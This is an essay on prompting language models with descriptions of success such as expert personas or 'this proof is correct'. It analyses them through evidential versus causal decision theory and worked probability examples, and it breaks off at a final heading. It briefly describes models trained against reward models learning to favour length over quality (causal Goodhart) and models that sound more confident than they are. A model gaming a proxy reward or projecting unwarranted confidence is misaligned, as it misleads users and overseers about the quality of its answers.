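# Prompting language-model agents with descriptions of success: does it produce success or only its signs?

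## News management and prompts that describe success

Prompts for language models often include a success description, a passage that states expertise, correctness or a good outcome as a fact. For example, a prompt may say that the answer comes from an expert, that the solution below is correct, or that a task has gone well. The practice relies on the fact that experts write differently from beginners and sound proofs read differently from broken ones. A program that continues text in keeping with what came before should therefore continue a passage about an expert in an expert's manner, though the continuation may not be right more often.

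Philosophers have argued about a similar gap since the 1970s. Evidential decision theory is the rule that people should choose the act that would lead them to expect the best outcome if they learned they had done it. Critics object that people who follow this rule will sometimes choose an act because it would be good news, even though it does nothing to cause the good outcome. The same objection seems to apply to a user who types "the following proof is correct" before any proof exists.

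### Evidential decision theory and the news

Suppose a person must choose among several acts. Write U(o) for how much she values an outcome o, and P(o | a) for the probability she gives to o on the supposition that she performs act a. The evidential value of the act is

V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. An evidential decision theorist picks the act with the highest V. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists among the attractions of this formula that it needs only ordinary conditional probability, and no account of what causation is.

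The trouble comes from the same feature. Conditional probability measures evidence, and evidence can run between events that have no influence on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has a simple example: someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads, which makes heads more likely on the next toss although the first toss does nothing to the second. Causal decision theorists therefore replace P(o | a) with the probability that o would come about if the person were to do a. One way to see what this changes is to separate out the facts that the act cannot influence. Call a full description of them K. In a simple case, where K and the act together fix the outcome, the two theories come to

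evidential value of a = Σ P(K | a) × U(K and a)

causal value of a = Σ P(K) × U(K and a)

with both sums running over the possible K. The only difference is that the evidential sum reweights the fixed facts according to what the act would indicate about them.

Choosing by evidential value can lead a patient to skip a doctor's visit she should make. Suppose 80% of people who go to the doctor are ill, compared with 10% of those who stay at home. Let an untreated illness count as −100, a treated one as −60, a wasted visit as −1, and a healthy day at home as 0. Going then has an evidential value of 0.8 × (−60) + 0.2 × (−1) = −48.2, and staying at home has 0.1 × (−100) = −10, so a patient who chooses by evidential value stays at home. But staying at home doesn't cure her if she is ill, and treatment would help. If her probability of being ill is 30% before she considers either act, the causal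 values are −18.7 for going and −30 for staying, so she should go.

In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out the distinction between evidential and causal decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they described the evidential quantity as a measure of news value, or auspiciousness, and the causal quantity as a measure of efficacy in reaching one's goals. David Lewis, another founder of causal decision theory, objected in *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted 1988) that the evidential rule commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Managing the news means choosing an act because it would be evidence of a good outcome, though it does not help to cause that outcome. Richard Jeffrey, who gave evidential decision theory its classic form, had held that preferring something as an act and preferring it as a news item come to the same thing, "for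 you make the news" (quoted by Gallow in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*).

Defenders of the evidential rule answer the medical case with the tickle defence. They argue that the patient can already feel whether she has symptoms, and once she takes what she feels into account, her decision whether to see the doctor doesn't change the probability that she is ill. Under the evidential rule, she should therefore see the doctor too.

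A comment on the online post *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* accepts this defence and adds an explanation of the patient's mistake that will matter for language models. Staying at home correlates with being healthy because people consult their symptoms before deciding. The patient who stays at home to get the good news that he is healthy relies on this correlation even though he refuses to consult his own symptoms.

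Gallow doubts that the defence works in every case. People do not always have access to their own beliefs and desires, and those who do may not know how these lead to their choices. Some people choose without reflecting, and an evidential decision theorist would still want to judge whether they chose well.

The best-known test of the dispute is Newcomb's problem. A person may take either a closed box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, taking one box has an evidential value of $950,000 and taking both has an evidential value of $51,000. Causal decision theorists still take both boxes, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and the transparent box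 adds $1,000 either way. Philosophers remain divided over who is right.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept Lewis's charge but deny that Newcomb's problem proves it. They argue that other theories also recommend taking only one box, and do so without managing the news. A functional decision theorist, for instance, asks what would follow if her decision procedure gave a different output. Since a predictor who has modelled that procedure is responding to its output, she counts the prediction among the things she can influence.

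They offer a different case instead. Captors privately flip a fair coin, and will free their prisoner if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds a light flashes, which is green with 90% probability after heads and red with 90% probability after tails. Whenever the prisoner sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash is also red. The captors erase his memory after each decision, and he is certain that he always makes the same decision when he sees red.

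He now sees red. If he refuses to pay, he should be 90% sure of torture. If he pays, the two flashes are either both red or green and red. If both are red, the second carries no information and the probability stays at 90%. If they are green and red, they cancel out and it falls to 50%. Since he cannot tell which round he is in, his probability of torture if he pays is between the two. Paying is therefore better news, and the evidential rule favours it, even though the coin has already landed. Causal and functional decision theorists both keep the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the calculation depends on a disputed question about how to update one's beliefs when one does not know what time it is, and that the case fails on one answer to it.

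### Language models, prompts and agents

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. To produce writing, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The prompt is the text the model starts from.

The model learns its probabilities from a very large body of existing writing. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes this process for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. At each point in hundreds of gigabytes of text, the correct answer was the token that came next in the original, and training adjusted the model to give that token a higher probability. This procedure does not mark passages as true or false, so a model learns to favour true statements only to the extent that truth helps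 to predict what people wrote.

A model with this training and no other is a base model. Given a question, it may answer or write another question, since both occur in real documents. Reynolds and McDonell stress that its probabilities cover how anybody might continue a text, rather than how one particular person would. On the simulator account, the model imitates whatever text-producing process best fits the prompt. Most people today use post-trained models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions or to earn rewards, such as a high rating from a human judge or a pass on a software test.

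An agent is a model connected to software that carries out its outputs, for example by running a command or editing a file, and returns the results to the model as text. The agent's prompt therefore grows as it works, and much of the added text is the model's own writing. If the model writes "the bug is now fixed", that sentence becomes part of the prompt for what it writes next.

### Describing success and asking for it

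Success descriptions come in two kinds. An expert persona attributes expertise to the model or to the character it writes as, as in "You are a world-class mathematician." An outcome stipulation describes the result, as in "The following proof is correct." A prompt can include one without the other, for example by introducing a brilliant mathematician who is about to make a mistake, or a correct proof by a student.

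A description of success differs from a request. "Check your work" asks for an operation without specifying the result, whereas "this work contains no errors" reports a result and asks for nothing. This difference corresponds to the one between signs and causes of success. A sign, such as a confident tone, accompanies success without producing it. A cause, such as checking a calculation, makes success more likely when someone brings it about. Requests usually ask for causes, but they can still fail, as in an example from Reynolds and McDonell. They gave GPT-3 the function f(x) = x × x, asked for f(f(3)), and added a line proposing to split the problem into steps. The model wrote out steps and correctly noted that f(3) is 9, but concluded that f(f(3)) is 27 instead of 81, so the request produced the layout of a worked solution with a wrong answer.

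In ordinary writing, a person who introduces a proof as correct has usually read it, so the proof's soundness is part of why they wrote the sentence. In a prompt, the user writes the same sentence before any proof exists. The news-management charge seems to apply to success descriptions in this respect, since the user has produced a sign of a sound proof without having one, much like the patient who stays at home to look healthy.

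The two cases also differ, because the patient's illness exists before she decides and her choice cannot affect it, whereas the model's answer does not exist until the model computes it, partly from the prompt. A success description can therefore cause a better answer, for instance by leading the model to write as careful people do, with intermediate steps that make mistakes less likely. It can also cause an answer that uses an expert's vocabulary but contains a beginner's mistakes. The prompt cannot change other things, such as the facts the model learned in training or, for an agent, whether a command it has already run succeeded.

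The link with evidential decision theory is explicit in some systems. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes agents that use a model to predict the future reward for every available action and then take the action with the highest prediction. This is the formula for V with a trained predictor supplying the probabilities. In a faster variant, the user writes a high reward into the input and the model produces an action that fits it, without comparing the alternatives. The stated reward is an outcome stipulation in numerical form. According to the post, this competes with the best reinforcement-learning agents of its time, but the model sometimes becomes confused when it cannot achieve the stated reward.

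### The masterful translator

Early users of GPT-3 traded prompting techniques on blogs and social media. Reynolds and McDonell made an early attempt to study these techniques systematically, and their paper contains what has become a standard example of a success description. To get GPT-3 to translate from French, OpenAI had used a bare instruction or a list of solved examples. Reynolds and McDonell instead gave the French phrase followed by "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English". The sentence combines an expert persona ("masterful") with an outcome stipulation ("flawlessly").

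They ran several prompts on two sizes of GPT-3, Babbage and Curie, and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Higher scores are better.

| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Labels "French:" and "English:" only, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
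| Masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The masterful translator prompt scored 10.6 points higher than OpenAI's format without examples on the smaller model, Babbage, and 14.2 points higher on the larger one, Curie. It also scored higher than a prompt with ten solved examples. But the prompt in the table's third row, which contains only the names of two languages, each followed by a colon, did about as well without any mention of skill. It scored three points lower than the masterful translator prompt on Babbage and slightly higher on Curie.

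The failures that Reynolds and McDonell observed suggest why. With OpenAI's format and no examples, GPT-3 often failed to translate at all, instead writing another French sentence or a row of blanks as if for a student to fill in. A prompt that makes the task unmistakable removes such failures and raises the average, even if no single translation gets any better. Reynolds and McDonell similarly argue that a good prompt must be inconsistent with unwanted continuations, and they credit both the translator sentence and the colon labels with achieving that. They did not test the translator sentence without "masterful" and "flawlessly", so their figures cannot separate the effect of the praise from the effect of a clear setting.

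Another of their prompts tells a story about an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds and simulates the person best qualified to answer a question. When the question was how humankind should ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, the machine in the resulting text produced Elon Musk, and the narrator said he had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. The description of expertise had produced a famous person, but not necessarily a qualified one.

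To find out whether a success description does more than this, an experimenter has to run the same model on the same tasks with and without it, and score the results by a standard that doesn't depend on the answer's wording, such as an answer key or a chess engine. This tests whether the description raises the share of correct results or only makes the answers sound more like those of somebody who gets them right.

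## What conditioning on success selects

A language model continues a prompt the way similar texts in its training data continued. If the sentence "the following proof is correct" had appeared only before correct proofs in that data, adding it to a prompt would restrict the model's predictions to texts with correct proofs. Restricting a probability distribution to the cases where some statement holds is called conditioning. Real prompts do this imperfectly, but a short formula for the ideal case shows which features of a text should become more common.

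Let S stand for the success of a text, such as a right answer, and a for any feature the text may have. The probability that a text both succeeds and has the feature comes out the same whichever of the two one considers first:

P(S) × P(a | S) = P(a) × P(S | a)

Dividing both sides by P(S) gives

P(a | S) = P(a) × P(S | a) / P(S)

The fraction P(S | a) / P(S) is the success rate of texts with the feature divided by the success rate of all texts. If texts with the feature succeed 1.2 times as often as texts in general, conditioning on success makes the feature 1.2 times as common. The fraction doesn't depend on why the feature and success go together, so a sign of success and a cause of success become more common by the same factor if texts with the sign succeed as often as texts with the cause.

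### Experts who sound confident

Suppose one writer in five is an expert. Experts sound confident 90% of the time and are right 90% of the time. The other writers sound confident 40% of the time and are right 30% of the time. Suppose also that tone and correctness are independent within each group, so an expert who sounds hesitant is as likely to be right as one who sounds confident. Overall, 50% of the texts sound confident (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) and 42% are right (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3).

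If we keep only the texts with right answers, experts wrote 43% of them (0.18 / 0.42), although they are only 20% of all writers. Experts sound confident more often than others, so the share of confident texts rises from 50% to 61%. A reader who knows nothing else about a text can also learn something from its tone, because confident texts are right 52% of the time and hesitant ones 32%.

But in this example, sounding confident doesn't make anyone right. If an editor rewrote every text in a confident tone, 42% would still be right, and readers could no longer learn anything from the tone. The editor's change is an intervention, which means it sets a variable from outside, so the variable's value is no longer evidence of its usual causes.

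A cause of success can produce the same statistics. Suppose that half of all writers check their work, and that checking raises a writer's chance of being right from 32% to 52%. Conditioning on a right answer would again raise the share of writers who check from 50% to 61%. But an editor who made everyone check would raise accuracy from 42% to 52%, whereas the editor who imposed a confident tone did not raise it at all.

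Developers can run into this problem when they train a model against a reward model, a second model that scores answers as a proxy for their real quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which might correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model could learn to favour length, and selecting for high scores would then produce longer answers that are no better. The paper calls this causal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable when people optimize for it.

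Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, tried something close to the editor's experiment on real models. They began the answers to trivia questions with one of 50 phrases, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", and let the model finish. Across four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 40% of the time after phrases that expressed certainty and 47% of the time after phrases that weakened the claim. On one set, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". The gap between emphatic phrases and hedges was about three points on GPT-4, compared with nearly eight on GPT-3.

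Confidence was therefore slightly harmful in these tests, where the example would lead us to expect no effect. Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in a popular training dataset and found that, on question-and-answer websites, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear in answers and expressions of certainty in questions. If the models learned from text like this, a confident phrase may have been poor evidence that a right answer would follow. Users may guess wrong about what a phrase indicates, because that depends on who used it and where.

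It also depends on the questions. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) measured how often language models' answers were right when they contained a given expression of confidence. For the same expression, that rate changed significantly with the kind of question, roughly in line with the model's overall accuracy. A number like the 52% above, which comes from one collection of texts, may therefore not hold for another.

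### Drawing a better writer

The editor changed only the tone. A success description can do more, because it can change the kind of writer the model imitates. Suppose the model can do what experts do but normally imitates experts and others in their usual proportions, so it is right 42% of the time. If a success description makes it imitate writers from the updated mix, with 43% experts, accuracy rises to 0.43 × 0.9 + 0.57 × 0.3, or 56%.

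If the model cannot do what experts do, imitating them changes only its tone. Such a model might be right 30% of the time whichever writer it imitates, but the same success description would still raise its share of confident answers from 50% to 61%. Between these extremes, a model that can match experts on half of the questions would improve its accuracy from 36% to 43%.

| Procedure | Sounds confident | Is right |
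|---|---|---|
| Take texts as they come | 50% | 42% |
| Keep only the confident texts | 100% | 52% |
| Rewrite every text in a confident tone | 100% | 42% |
| Draw the writer from the updated mix, with experts' ability | 61% | 56% |
| Draw the writer from the updated mix, without experts' ability | 61% | 30% |
| Always imitate an expert, with experts' ability | 90% | 90% |

Conditioning on a right answer yields right answers only 56% of the time because 57% of the right answers came from writers who were not experts and happened to be right on that occasion. A model that imitates these writers on a new question is right only 30% of the time, which is their usual rate. Russo (2026) makes a similar point about luck in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, which studies the related practice of training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Successful attempts include both good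 actions and lucky events, and imitation reproduces only the actions.

In principle, a model could apply the formula to every word, including those of the answer. It would then always be right, since wrong answers have zero probability among texts with right answers. But this requires the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When it cannot, it may still predict well how the author of a right answer would write. Conditioning can therefore improve a text's style more easily than its content.

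A prompt also gives the model less information than the formula assumes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a program that predicts what a camera in a vault will show. One can ask this program what follows if the camera shows a diamond, but not what follows if the diamond is really there, because a thief may have put a screen in front of the camera. Similarly, a prompt establishes only that certain words appear in a text, and the model has to infer the circumstances that most likely produced them.

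This can greatly weaken the effect. Suppose people write "this answer is right" twice as often with right answers as with wrong ones. The sentence then raises the probability that the writer is an expert from 20% to only 27%. A model that had experts' ability and drew its writer from this mix would be right 46% of the time, four points more than without the sentence. If the sentence were perfectly reliable, the gain would be 14 points.

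### Sampling and maximising

Conditioning on success resembles evidential decision theory but uses the same probabilities differently. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, an act's evidential value is P(S | a), and the evidential rule picks the act with the highest value. Conditioning multiplies P(S | a) by P(a), the act's usual frequency, and draws an act at random from the resulting distribution. Suppose one act always succeeds, but people choose it only once in a thousand cases. The evidential rule would pick it every time, while conditioning would raise its frequency only to about one in 420 if the overall success rate is 42%.

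Russo illustrates the difference with a choice between two levers. One pays out 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the player initially pulls each equally often. Conditioning on a payout leads the player to pull the better lever 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. A player who maximised the success rate would pull the better lever every time and win 50.5% of the time.

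Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never makes a decision-maker less successful. For a single choice, the proportional improvement equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the acts' success rates to their average. In the example of the writers, the success rates are 90% and 30%, the average is 42% and the standard deviation is 24 points. The square of 24/42 is 0.33, so accuracy rises by a third, from 42% to 56%.

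The proof assumes that acts work as well for the imitator as they did in the records. This assumption fails if we treat tone as the act. A model that chose a confident tone 61% of the time might appear likely to be right 44% of the time, because confident texts in the records are right more often. Its real accuracy would still be 42%, because changing the tone does not change who is writing.

Repeated conditioning comes closer to maximising. A developer can train a model on its successful outputs, collect new outputs and train it again. In the example, each round triples the odds that the model imitates an expert, so a model with experts' ability would go from 42% right answers to 56%, 72% and then 82%. A prompt applies the formula at most once. Under the evidential rule, the model would imitate an expert every time from the start and get 90% of answers right.

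Asking for a more impressive success does not always help. Russo considers 100 levers with payouts between 0 and 1. One lever reliably pays about 0.9, while the others pay 0.5 on average but often pay close to 0 or 1. Conditioning on a payout above 0.8 favours the reliable lever, which exceeds that threshold 92% of the time, compared with about 30% for a typical erratic lever. But conditioning on a payout above 0.99 favours the erratic levers, because a typical one exceeds that threshold about 6% of the time and the reliable lever only 1.5%. Agents that act on a stated target reward, such as Decision Transformers, can have this problem. Prompting a language model for a work of genius might cause it too, if bold failures and works of genius begin in similar ways.

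### Who manages the news

Choosing to include a success description in a prompt helps to cause the output. Evidential and causal decision theory differ only over facts that an act cannot influence, and most of what a user cares about in an answer, including the kind of writer the model imitates, depends on the prompt. If she has found that a success description raises the share of right answers, evidential and causal decision theorists would both advise her to use it.

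She would be managing the news if her reason were instead that proofs introduced as correct usually are correct. This is a fact about how people write, and it would remain true even if the sentence had no effect on the model. She could also mislead herself when she reads the result. In the example, a confident text is right 52% of the time if nobody has tampered with the tone, but only 42% of the time if she has imposed the tone herself. She is then in a similar position to the prisoner in Isaacs and Levinstein's example, who pays to make a signal uninformative.

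It is harder to accuse the model of managing the news, because a base model does not choose a text for its good outcome. It would continue a story about a failed proof by the same method. What can go wrong is its inference from the prompt. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025), in *A Tale of Two Structures*, describe human writing as a process in which a hidden context, such as what the writer has in mind, first produces the opening of a text. The context and the opening together then produce the rest. When a user supplies the opening, it no longer comes from the context, so on this account prompting is an intervention. Writing c for the context and do(opening) for an opening set from outside, the right prediction would be

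P(rest | do(opening)) = Σ P(c) × P(rest | opening, c)

A language model learns a different quantity from its training data:

P(rest | opening) = Σ P(c | opening) × P(rest | opening, c)

Suppose c is whether the writer is an expert and the opening is a confident first sentence. The first formula keeps the probability that the writer is an expert at 20%, which gives a 42% chance of a right answer. Experts open confidently more often than other writers do, so the second formula raises the probability of an expert to 36% and the chance of a right answer to 52%.

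The second prediction would be a mistake if some real person were going to finish the text. But the model itself finishes the text, and nothing settles what kind of writer it will imitate until it does so. If it has experts' ability, imitating an expert 36% of the time makes it right 52% of the time, so the prediction comes true because the model acts on it. This is close to Jeffrey's point that the agent makes the news. If the model lacks experts' ability, the same inference gives it only an expert's manner.

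The user and the model together come closest to the agent that Lewis criticised. The user wants success, and the model supplies conditional probabilities that do not distinguish signs of success from its causes. They produce text because it fits with a good outcome. They manage the news to the extent that this changes features such as tone without making the answer more likely to be right.

### Evidential agents and the tickle defence

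Raymond Douglas argues in *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* that developers can combine both roles in a single system. Douglas classes agents that take the action with the highest predicted reward as evidential decision theorists, and expects them to take one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate with copies of themselves. Douglas also expects them to struggle with causation, and links this weakness to the false statements language models produce. Douglas says developers could instead build causal decision theorists by training the model to treat an agent's actions as interventions.

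In a reply to the post, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld accepts that an agent that maximises predicted reward given its action looks like an evidential decision theorist, at least for a single decision, but he asks where its predictions come from. An agent that always takes the act with the best prediction never tests its predictions about the others. Offered a choice between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note, it might predict that taking the ten would bring it nothing. It would then take the five and never discover the mistake. The standard remedy is to make the agent act partly at random during training. Oesterheld points out that in problems like Newcomb's, this tends to produce the behaviour that causal decision theory recommends, which makes Douglas's expectation about Newcomb's problem less secure.

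Learning from experts creates another difficulty. Suppose success depends on matching an act to a fact that the experts in the training data can see but the agent cannot. The experts always match it, so the model learns that every act goes with success, and the agent predicts success whatever it does. Oesterheld describes this as a shift between training and use, because acts depended on the fact in training and no longer do. The patient who stays at home for the sake of good news makes the same mistake.

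Oesterheld's remedy is to change the predictions to suit the new situation. Let X be the hidden fact, A the act and U the resulting utility. The predictions from training are

P(X, U | A) = P(X | A) × P(U | A, X)

and the corrected ones are

P′(X, U | A) = P(X) × P(U | A, X)

The correction stops the agent from inferring anything about X from its own act. In this setting it gives the same answer as an intervention on A, but Oesterheld argues that one can derive the correction without a theory of causation, by describing how the agent now chooses. On this view, evidential decision theory does not need to change, because an evidential decision theorist with accurate beliefs would already use the corrected probabilities.

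This is the tickle defence in another form. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, defines a tickle as a reliable signal of the underlying state. In the medical case, the tickle is the patient's symptoms. In Newcomb's problem, it could be a feeling in the agent's left little finger whenever the closed box contains the million, and evidential and causal decision theory would then both recommend taking both boxes. People do not normally have such a signal, so the philosopher Ellery Eells proposed that an agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires could serve as the tickle.

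In the example of the writers, the hidden fact is expertise, the act is the choice of tone, and the utility is a right answer. With the probabilities from training, the chance of a right answer is 52% given a confident tone and 32% given a hesitant one, so an evidential decision theorist would always choose to sound confident. With the corrected probabilities, the chance is 42% for both tones. If the agent also knows its own ability, the chance is 90% for an expert and 30% for anyone else, regardless of tone. In both of these corrected cases, tone provides no further evidence about whether the answer is right, so an evidential decision theorist would have no reason to prefer sounding confident.

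A success description can still help a model that knows its own ability. Suppose a model has experts' ability and knows it, but normally imitates the usual mix of writers. Its expected share of right answers is still 90% if it imitates an expert, compared with 42% if it imitates the usual mix, because the choice of writer affects how it uses its knowledge. Evidential and causal decision theorists would both recommend imitating the expert. Oesterheld's reply therefore succeeds in this example, because it removes the evidential rule's preference for the sign of success while keeping its preference for the cause.

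The reply depends on knowing which variable to hold fixed. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) discusses a gene that causes both smoking and cancer in a world where smoking is harmless. A naive evidential decision theorist would avoid smoking. A more sophisticated one holds fixed the gene, or a craving through which it acts, and sees that smoking makes no difference to the chance of cancer. Vassend argues that this is causal reasoning under another name, while Oesterheld denies that the correction requires causal reasoning.

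A variation on the example favours Vassend. Suppose writers who sound confident are right more often because committing to a claim makes them check it. Making these writers sound confident would now improve their accuracy, but holding checking fixed would make tone look useless, just as holding expertise fixed did. Treating the two cases differently requires knowing that expertise comes before tone and checking comes after it. Oesterheld makes a related point about the work Douglas cites for building causal agents, which assumes the causal relations and does not explain how to tell such cases apart.

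Whether the defence helps in practice depends on whether the system has anything like a tickle. Huttegger objects that Eells never makes clear where the relevant beliefs and desires come from, or whether they are the agent's initial or final ones. A language model raises a similar difficulty, because it can learn from human writing how tone relates to ability among human writers without learning which questions it can answer itself.

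There is some evidence that a model's tone is a poor guide to how well it can answer. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) compared how uncertain Llama 3.1 sounded on trivia questions with a measure of how uncertain it was about the meaning of its answer. The two sometimes differed, and the paper attributes some false answers to the mismatch. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) strengthened 20 internal features linked to expressions of uncertainty in Qwen3-4B, a small model, which made its answers sound less certain. A model that sounds like an expert may therefore have no reliable information about whether it can answer like one, and without that information it cannot make the correction that the tickle defence requires.

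## How a model interprets a description of its own expertise

A prompt that begins "You are a world-class mathematician" can affect a language model in at least two ways. The model may treat the sentence as evidence about who is writing and continue as such a person would (the simulator account). Or a post-trained model may treat it as an instruction to answer in a mathematician's manner, much as it would treat an instruction to answer in French (the instruction reading).

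Imitating better writers can make a model's answers more accurate, but asking it to sound like a mathematician helps less if developers have already trained it to answer as well as it can.

### Simulators and simulated characters

The simulator account comes from a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. Janus distinguished the simulator, which is the model, from the simulacra, the characters and other things that appear in its text. The essay compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in an exam but are not what the exam tests. Similarly, a wrong answer may show only that the model was simulating somebody who would get the question wrong, and another prompt might get the right answer from the same model.

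The prompt is therefore evidence about which process wrote the text. A short prompt fits many processes, and the model does not have to settle on one. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and answers questions about it, while a model only writes answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, regenerating the model's reply sometimes produces a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, a prompt about a mathematician fits characters of varying ability, and their probabilities change as the text grows.

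Janus also argued that a model can get better at prediction without imitating better agents, and called this the prediction orthogonality thesis. For example, a better model should reproduce a weak pupil's algebra more faithfully, including the errors. A model's characters can be less capable than the model itself, but not more capable. Cleo Nardo makes a similar point about common misconceptions in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023). Many people write that red angers bulls, so even a perfect model of the internet would often repeat the claim.

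A model can contain knowledge that the character it is simulating lacks. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the hypothetical example of a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A model trained to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics could do so by simulating Bob, even though it could have answered as Alice. A description of success might have the opposite effect, leading the model to simulate Alice instead of Bob.

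A description of expertise cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. Shanahan and colleagues consider a model whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. The model may confidently name France, the 2018 winners, as world champions. They would expect this of a simulator playing a knowledgeable person in 2018. Describing that person as a football expert would not give the model the 2022 result.

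Even when the model has the knowledge, imitating an expert's finished text can be a poor way to reach the expert's answer. Published solutions leave out much of the work that led to them, so a model that goes straight to writing one may skip steps it needs. Janus raised this concern about prompts that ask a model to predict how people in the distant future solved a hard research problem.

### When praise points to fiction

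Nardo applies the simulator account to prompts that flatter a character. In one example, Alice is sitting in the Bodleian Library in Oxford, and Bob asks her for the capital of France. The prompt says that she is smart and honest, has instant access to an encyclopaedia, and never repeats misconceptions. According to Nardo, a prompt like this normally works better than the bare question because people introduced this way in internet text are more likely to answer correctly. More generally, Nardo claims that flattery increases accuracy if and only if characters with that description answer correctly more often in the training text.

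The condition implies that more praise can make a model's answers worse. Nardo's second character, Jane, has an IQ of 9000 and a computer of unlimited power. A truthful writer would not describe anyone this way, so the description is evidence that the text is fiction. Geniuses in bad films invent gadgets, talk technical nonsense, and make stupid mistakes when the plot requires them. A model that continues such a story well would be more likely to have Jane invent a gadget than to have her give a correct blueprint for it. Nardo therefore expects Jane to make more stupid mistakes than Alice.

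A user might try to fix this by adding that the story about Jane is completely true. Nardo replies that nothing makes this sentence more trustworthy than the rest of the prompt. Readers can learn from a book's blurb whether it is a novel because the blurb is not part of the story, but anything the user adds to a prompt becomes more text of uncertain origin. If the story is unbelievable enough, the model can treat the assurance as fiction too.

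Stating that a character never makes mistakes could also backfire, because denying something can suggest that it happens. Nardo observes that a forum rule against discussing pink elephants is evidence that people on the forum discuss them. Novelists may tell readers that a character is infallible shortly before the character's great mistake. Stipulating an outcome, as in "her answer was flawless", could likewise suggest a mistake, although in most ordinary writing it would not.

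Nardo gives no measurements, and the condition is neither sufficient nor necessary. A model without experts' ability would gain only their manner, even from praise that accompanies correct answers. Praise can also help just by clarifying the task, as the sentence about the masterful translator may have done.

### How much praise is too much

Suppose that 90% of texts are factual and the rest are fiction. Characters who are not praised answer questions correctly 70% of the time in factual texts and 50% of the time in fiction. Praised characters are right 90% of the time in factual texts, but still 50% of the time in fiction. Modest praise, such as "a knowledgeable librarian", appears in 2% of factual texts and 4% of fiction. Absurd praise, such as an IQ of 9000, appears in 0.001% of factual texts and 0.1% of fiction. Suppose also that the model can do whatever these characters can do.

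The expected accuracy after praise depends on how likely the text is to be factual:

P(right | praise) = P(factual | praise) × 0.9 + P(fiction | praise) × 0.5

Factual texts with modest praise make up 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% of all texts, and fictional texts with modest praise make up 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.4%. A text with modest praise is therefore factual with probability 1.8 / 2.2, or 82%, and the expected accuracy is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.5, or 83%. The same calculation for absurd praise gives a much lower figure.

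| Praise in the prompt | Probability that the text is factual | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 68% |
| Modest | 82% | 83% |
| Absurd | 8% | 53% |

Modest praise makes the text more likely to be fiction, but accuracy still rises because praised characters in factual texts are so reliable. Absurd praise is 100 times as common in fiction as in factual texts, so the higher chance of fiction outweighs this advantage. With these numbers, praise improves accuracy as long as the text remains more than 45% likely to be factual, which holds until the praise is 11 times as common in fiction as in factual texts.

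The example also shows that assuring the model that a description is true may help little. Suppose the user adds to the absurd praise that the story is true. If such assurances are equally common in factual texts and fiction, the expected accuracy stays at 53%. If they are twice as common in factual texts, it rises to 56%, and if they are twice as common in fiction, it falls to 52%. The assurance would have to be about nine times as common in factual texts as in fiction to restore the 68% accuracy expected without any praise.

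One wrong answer elsewhere in the prompt can remove almost all the benefit of modest praise. Suppose the user includes an earlier question and the praised character's reply. If the reply is right, the text becomes 89% likely to be factual, and the expected accuracy on the next question rises from 83% to 86%. If the reply is wrong, these figures fall to 47% and 69%. Nardo describes a similar asymmetry in chatbots, where a rude reply rules out a polite character but a rude character may still reply politely.

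The frequencies in this example stand for probabilities the model has learned, which may differ from how often the phrases appear in its training data. Most prompts never occurred in that data, so the model has to generalise from similar descriptions. Searching the internet for "distinguished professor" therefore cannot settle whether the phrase counts as modest praise.

### The assistant as a character

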